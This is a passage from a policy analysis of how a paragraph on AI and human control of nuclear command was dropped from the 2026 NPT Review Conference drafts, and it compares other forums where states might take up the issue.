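The sentence ruling out risk reduction as a substitute for disarmament is harder to trace. The 2022 draft had a similar line, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative asked for one in WP.32. Viet appears to have included it in the zero draft, in a paragraph on engagement by the nuclear-weapon states. In Rev.1 he appears to have moved it to the start of the paragraph on risk-reduction measures, where it would qualify everything that followed. It seems to have stayed there in Rev.2. Neither Elbahtimy's analysis of Rev.3 nor the United Nations' list of deletions mentions it, so it is unclear whether the last two drafts kept it.

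The passage around it did change. Sethi and Samudra report that the early drafts presented risk reduction as eventually leading to elimination, while the final draft used the phrase "strategic risk reduction". The New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states including Brazil, Egypt and Ireland, complained that this "opened the door for more conditionalities". It feared that the nuclear-weapon states would put off disarmament until they considered their relations stable enough. Even if the sentence had survived, it would have reassured the coalition less than before.

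### What was left in Rev.4

Viet issued the last draft early on Friday 22 May. The United Nations calls it Rev.4, while some analysts call it CRP.4. The draft kept the phrase on emerging technologies but did not restore any text on AI or human control.

The last draft also weakened the best remaining opportunity for other states to ask about AI. Under Rev.3, each nuclear-weapon state would have had a session at Review Conferences to discuss its national report, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs would have collected questions beforehand. France, Russia and the United States had all referred to human control in their 2026 reports, so another party could have asked what they meant by it. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) found that the last draft limited the arrangement to the next review cycle, removed the words "interactive discussion" and moved the sessions into a "private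 plenary".

On the final day, the United States tried to save the section on the review process by proposing to adopt it as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but China and Russia objected to taking one part out of the package, and Viet concluded that there was no consensus.

### Who wanted the paragraph removed

Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command and control in earlier drafts, and that it insisted on wording "so hedged as to be meaningless". He blames Washington as much as Moscow for the state of the treaty, so he had no obvious interest in protecting the Western governments on this point. Sethi and Samudra also name Russia as an opponent and say it called the reference to human control unnecessary, but they do not say it was the only one.

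Russia's own statements are less informative. Its main disarmament speech, Andrey Belousov's *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2026), dates from 5 May, the day before the zero draft, so it cannot be a response to the paragraph. But an objection that the sentence was unnecessary fits Russia's earlier record, which combined a "decisive role" for human judgement with resistance to terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements. Russia may be willing to describe its own practice but not to accept a shared standard that others could use to judge it.

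There is less evidence about the other four. In its report on the debates of 14 and 15 May, the Arms Control Association describes several objections to other parts of Rev.1:

- China opposed the wording on arms control among all five nuclear-weapon states.
- France and Russia objected to the added urgency on disarmament.
- Russia and the United States opposed a call for no-first-use policies.
- France and the United States rejected even a neutral reference to the nuclear ban treaty.

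The report mentions no objection to the AI paragraph, not even Russia's, so it is only weak evidence that China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States accepted the text.

The three Western governments had reasons to accept the paragraph, since Rev.1 and Rev.2 appear to have welcomed their existing statements and called for less than they had already pledged. But five months earlier, all three had joined Russia in voting against the General Assembly's resolution. They may have preferred to let Russia object for them.

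*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that all five recognised nuclear-weapon states "worked together to methodically eliminate more specific elements" from the drafts. These elements were commitments that would have reduced the number and role of nuclear weapons, and the passage does not mention AI. Sethi and Samudra go further and conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human responsibility for nuclear use as a bargaining chip. This is possible, but Russia is the only objector they name, and the other four had all affirmed some form of human control.

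The talks from 19 May were private, so several questions remain open. Other governments may have supported Russia, or someone may have offered a compromise that Russia refused. Viet may also have dropped the paragraph without a final demand from anyone, because he was halving the number of operative paragraphs and knew that this one was contested. In the same draft he removed all references to New START, the expired treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals, which had been a major point of friction with Washington. Delegations in such talks trade concessions across subjects, so a supporter of the AI language could have given it up to protect something else.

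Some of the earlier discussions were private too. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 3* notes that the subsidiary bodies, smaller groups that worked under each Main Committee, were closed to civil society. Under the consensus rule, Russia's objection would have been enough to remove the paragraph, but other states may also have wanted it out.

Rauf and Elbahtimy also disagree about when the paragraph was deleted. Rauf says it was cut in the last draft, but Elbahtimy described the deletion on 21 May, before that draft existed, and quoted the phrase that had replaced the paragraph. Elbahtimy's account is more reliable on this point, and it means the AI language was removed before the final day's dispute over Iran.

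### Why the conference failed

Paragraph 15 was the only paragraph in the last draft in brackets, which diplomats use to mark text they have not agreed on. It expressed serious concern about states that had not complied with their inspection agreements and declared that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons".

Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that criticized Iran. Iran refused to accept it and also objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage on the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA inspection. The United States and Iran had argued since the first day, when the United States opposed Iran's nomination as one of the conference's largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

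Viet could have put the draft forward and made a state block it in public. He decided not to, and later said he wanted to stay neutral. He told reporters that more than one section had caused difficulties, but he called the wording on Iran "a very important reason" for the failure.

The United States told the closing session that it had been prepared to accept Rev.4, and blamed Iran. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the draft to the conference for adoption. Neither position shows whether either government would have accepted a text that still included language on human control. The United Nations account of the closing statements records complaints about Iran, Ukraine and North Korea, but none about AI.

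Elbahtimy thinks that disagreements besides the one involving Iran could also have blocked the draft, and that by the end many of the treaty's traditional supporters no longer cared much whether it passed. Viet had cut so much from the draft to satisfy the nuclear-weapon states that other governments had little left to defend.

Removing the AI paragraph did not bring the United States and Iran any closer to agreement, and restoring it would not have either. If they had settled their dispute and the other parties had accepted Rev.4, the first agreed outcome since 2010 would have called for discussions of emerging technologies but included nothing about human control. The parties can next take up the question at a Preparatory Committee session in Vienna in 2028, and the next Review Conference is due in New York in 2031.

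## Whether the NPT or another forum should deal with the question

The next NPT preparatory session is not until 2028, and governments that want something on AI in nuclear command and control before then have already taken the issue to other forums. Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) says the May conference "failed to address the nexus between AI and nuclear weapons". Most of the other forums can agree on a text, but usually without the governments that would have to carry it out.

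### What the NPT offers

The NPT review process is the only forum where the five nuclear-weapon states meet nearly every other government as parties to a treaty bargain. Any state can criticise the American or Chinese arsenal at the UN General Assembly, but at a Review Conference a non-nuclear-weapon state can add that it gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for their promise under Article VI to pursue negotiations on disarmament. That gives it some claim to know how they run their arsenals until they disarm.

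Article VI is a loose fit, because a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons would not remove any warheads. The action plan that the parties adopted in 2010 is an easier basis. Action 5 called on the five nuclear-weapon states to work together on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear use, among other things, and Actions 20 and 21 dealt with reporting. A 2025 General Assembly resolution on a "common roadmap" to disarmament, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites Action 21 in its request for information on nuclear doctrines and risk-reduction measures. A report on how people check AI-assisted warnings would fit that request without a new mandate.

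The NPT is also where France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their 2022 pledge on human control. Delegates there can ask the three governments what they meant by "critical" actions in their own paper, a question that is harder to dismiss than a demand from outside. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 conference that the treaty had to evolve to survive in an age of AI, as the United Nations (2026) reported.

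### Objections that apply to the NPT, and some that apply everywhere

The NPT review process requires consensus, which makes it an unreliable place to reach agreement. Disputes over Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026 blocked entire documents, and Russia alone could block the AI paragraph. But consensus would also have made the paragraph matter, because if China and Russia had accepted it, other governments could have held them to it. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on the same subject won 118 votes, none from a nuclear-armed state.

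Four nuclear-armed states are outside the treaty: India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. Their absence is a serious problem in South Asia, where a government would have only a few minutes to judge an incoming missile and respond. NPT parties could address a sentence to every state with nuclear weapons, but India and Pakistan would have had no part in writing it. Some parties might also refuse to draft standards of good practice for arsenals the treaty does not recognise, because doing so could look like accepting those arsenals.

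Nobody has a good way to verify human control. International inspectors can measure nuclear material and compare it with a state's accounts, but a visit to a command centre would not show them whether an officer examines an alert or just confirms it, and engineers could change the software after the inspectors left. In 2025 the General Assembly decided to set up a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, with technical help from UNIDIR. The group will meet between January 2027 and September 2029. Its suggested subjects include warheads, delivery vehicles and nuclear facilities, but not command systems or software.

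Governments also keep most of the relevant facts secret. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the resolution on AI in nuclear command, asks them only to inform other states voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". A government could still disclose that two independent kinds of sensor must agree before an alert reaches the leader, or that outside experts reviewed its software in a given year, without revealing how to fool the sensors or the software.

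Secrecy and the difficulty of verification are reasons to expect little from any promise of human control. They would cause the same problems in Geneva as in Seoul, so they do not help much in choosing a forum.

### The disarmament objection

Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement and parties to the TPNW, the treaty banning nuclear weapons, object to the whole approach. In the Non-Aligned argument, as Rauf sets it out, the duty to disarm is unconditional, and states without nuclear weapons did not agree to wait until the great powers felt safe enough to disarm. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that Article VI negotiations must lead to disarmament, and in 2000 the five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. A rule about who may order a launch would require far less of them, and it would regulate weapons they have promised to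 give up.

The harm these states fear would be gradual. A government that promises human control can present itself as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. When others ask about the size of its arsenal, its diplomats can talk about safety instead. If the danger of an accident does fall, campaigners lose one of their best arguments for disarmament. Mexico told the 2026 conference that nuclear-armed states do not disarm by talking to one another, and that calls for such talks might "idealise a supposed stability predicated on nuclear weapons". It added that this notion erodes the NPT.

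Mexico's argument was about dialogue, but it also applies to AI. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, quotes the Italian legislator Laura Boldrini as saying that some of the nuclear weapons systems now being funded are meant to operate until 2085 or even past 2100. A state that adds an AI warning system to such weapons is also investing in keeping them, however well it tests the system.

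At the close of the conference, the US delegate gave these states more reason for suspicion by saying that the NPT "is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty". Canada, although a NATO ally, rejected this statement and asked the nuclear-weapon states to "honour their word".

Supporters of interim measures can reply that disarmament would take years even if it went well, and that a false alarm could come at any time before then. A government can want disarmament and still want a person to check warnings until it is complete. Some interim measures also make disarmament easier. Once missiles are off high alert, military planners depend less on being able to fire them quickly. Officials who are used to explaining their doctrine to other states may find it less strange to account for their warheads. A promise of human control does less to make disarmament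 easier than lower alert levels would, because a state can keep the promise with every missile ready to launch.

Diplomats have tried to settle the argument through the wording of resolutions. The "common roadmap" resolution supports risk reduction but repeats the 2022 draft's line that risk reduction is neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for disarmament. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records a vote of 147 to 5 on this resolution, with China, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Russia against. The resolution on AI attaches "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" to each of its main requests. These phrases make it easier for disarmament advocates to vote yes, but they cannot stop a government from treating interim measures as permanent.

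The fear in its simplest form, that the nuclear-weapon states would offer human control in place of disarmament, did not come true in 2026. The final drafts contained no commitment to human control, and they had lost much of their disarmament language too.

### Disarmament states that want limits on AI

Some of the governments most committed to abolishing nuclear weapons have also done the most to get AI language adopted. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico submitted the draft of the 2025 resolution, according to the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). All six are parties to the ban treaty. Cameroon told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that "no algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity", as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* reports. The *Monitor*, which disarmament campaigners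 produce, dismisses nuclear deterrence as bankrupt but still presents Mexico's resolution as an effort to prevent a catastrophe.

Mexico has been the most persistent. In early November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, said it was promoting an international initiative to keep AI from deciding on the use of weapons of mass destruction (Luna, 2026, *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva*). Later that month, at the same forum where Boldrini spoke, the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto warned that fast AI systems could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis. He also acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately.

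Mexico objects to "stability" because it worries that risk reduction will become a substitute for disarmament. It is willing to call for human control as long as the text treats nuclear weapons as temporary. That leaves room for a deal with the governments that care mainly about risk reduction, but the wording has to be strong enough to satisfy Mexico without losing the nuclear-weapon states. Viet did not find such wording in 2026.

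### The alternatives

The table compares the NPT with the main alternatives, including the P5 process (regular talks among the five nuclear-weapon states) and REAIM (a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain).

| Forum | Membership | Decision rule | Legal force | Agreed wording on AI and nuclear weapons | Main objectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT Review Conference | 191 parties, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Consensus in practice | Political commitments under a binding treaty | None; the 2026 paragraph was deleted | Russia |
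| P5 process | The five nuclear-weapon states | All five must agree | Political | No joint text | China resists five-way arms control |
| UN General Assembly | 193 states, including all nine nuclear-armed states | Vote, with no veto | Recommendation | Human control and oversight over nuclear command systems | France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, UK, US |
| REAIM | Open; nearly 100 countries in 2024 | Each government decides whether to endorse | None | People should make the key decisions on nuclear use | China in 2024; China and the US in 2026 |
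| TPNW review conference | 75 parties, none nuclear-armed | Consensus if possible, otherwise a vote | The treaty binds its parties; declarations are political | Nuclear-armed states should ensure human control | All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away |

The P5 process would suit a detailed discussion best. Officials from the five could share information about their warning systems that they would not share with 186 other governments. In 2026 the United States proposed talks among all five on strategic stability, which broadly means ensuring that none of them has a reason to strike first. AI in early warning would be an obvious subject. But China opposed the Review Conference's wording on five-way arms control, and it says the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. Russia and the United States hold about 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons.

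A modest task for the five nuclear-weapon states would be to define "human control". They have agreed on vocabulary before, in a glossary of nuclear terms published in 2015, which China led them in compiling. Other states would still have to rely on the five's own account of what happens in practice, and the disarmament states distrust private talks among the five.

### The General Assembly's 2025 resolution

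The UN General Assembly has produced the most demanding text so far. Its resolution 80/23, adopted on 1 December 2025, covers nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, while the later NPT drafts appear to have covered only decisions. The resolution also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies showing how they put human control into practice. If "nuclear-weapon states" has its NPT meaning, this request leaves out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, but the resolution's main demand is not limited in this way.

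Nine states voted against it: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 44 abstained. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every state with nuclear weapons opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. The committee vote on 6 November was almost the same, at 115 to 8, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

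The French and British votes seem odd because the preamble quotes their own pledge. A companion resolution on military AI in general may help explain them. It passed by 167 votes to 5, and neither France nor the United Kingdom opposed it or abstained. They seem willing to discuss military AI at the UN but unwilling to let the Assembly make demands about nuclear command. Russia and the United States voted against both resolutions.

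*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an analysis from the Indian think tank ORF, describes the resolution as a cautious step limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The resolution's supporters did not mean it to replace the NPT. Its text calls for work in "meetings of parties to relevant treaties" as well as in UN bodies. It also put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. It is unclear whether the Assembly has adopted a successor resolution.

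### REAIM and the ban treaty

REAIM has attracted governments that rarely agree on nuclear matters. At its 2024 summit in Seoul, officials adopted a blueprint under which people, not AI, should make the key decisions on nuclear use, as The Manila Times (2024) reported. Nearly 100 countries took part, including China and the United States, but only about 60 endorsed the blueprint, and China was not among them. Organisers postponed the third summit, as SIPRI notes, and when it met in Spain in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed its declaration. A voluntary forum can gather signatures quickly, but a major power can stay out with few consequences.

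The first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) ran from 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York. *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report published by 95.5 WSB, says the 75 parties called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned of the risks of building AI into command systems. Another 26 states attended as signatories and 46 as observers, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

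No party to the TPNW has nuclear weapons, so the call binds no state that could act on it. The treaty text, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, requires states with obligations to remove or eliminate weapons to report their progress at each meeting until they finish. The treaty is therefore designed to end nuclear command systems and has no procedure for making them safer.

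The conference was able to do more on other subjects. It agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, which can start without any nuclear-armed state taking part. Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, also credited the meeting with influencing the nuclear powers, citing a new British inquiry into test veterans and a wider French compensation law. The timing is consistent with her claim, but both measures concern past tests, and neither government has shown any sign of changing how it runs its weapons because of the TPNW.

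The call is more useful as evidence of what the disarmament states want. These governments reject nuclear deterrence altogether, but they still asked for human control in the meantime. That will make it harder for a nuclear-weapon state to argue in 2028 that AI language is a Western distraction from disarmament.

### What researchers and campaigners propose

The most developed proposal, which needs no forum, comes from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026. The essay calls for every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are independent, periodic examinations of how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The essay argues that past reviews relied on assumptions that may no longer hold, such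 as that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. It adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand the AI.

A review could test whether officers can recognise false alarms, which a human-control pledge takes for granted. Reviewers could feed simulated attacks into a copy of the warning system and count how often the officers on duty identify the alarms as false. This would not require any NPT text, and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could do it as easily as the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the treaty.

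Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, puts more weight on restraint by the nuclear-armed states. In the association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he warns that faster operations may endanger human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. He quotes the head of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to its mission. A year earlier, the command's previous head still spoke of a gap to bridge. The 2026 remark is about analysing data across the whole command and does not show that AI has a part in launch orders, but it makes waiting until the next Review Conference look worse.

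SIPRI's researchers pointed out that states have not settled which actions are "critical" to a nuclear decision. The five nuclear-weapon states could agree on this among themselves, and any two rivals could do so for their own relationship. UNIDIR's research on cyber risks to AI systems is mainly useful to the national reviewers. A promise not to interfere with another country's command systems would have to include the states that might interfere, and India and Pakistan could make one bilaterally.

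Of the proposals, regular public questioning of the five nuclear-weapon states depends most on the NPT. The "common roadmap" resolution calls for an open discussion of their national reports with other states and civil society at future NPT meetings. The last 2026 draft removed a similar provision. If the parties restore it, a government without nuclear weapons could ask each of the five in 2028 whether it has carried out a fail-safe review that covers AI, who conducted the review, and what it changed afterwards.
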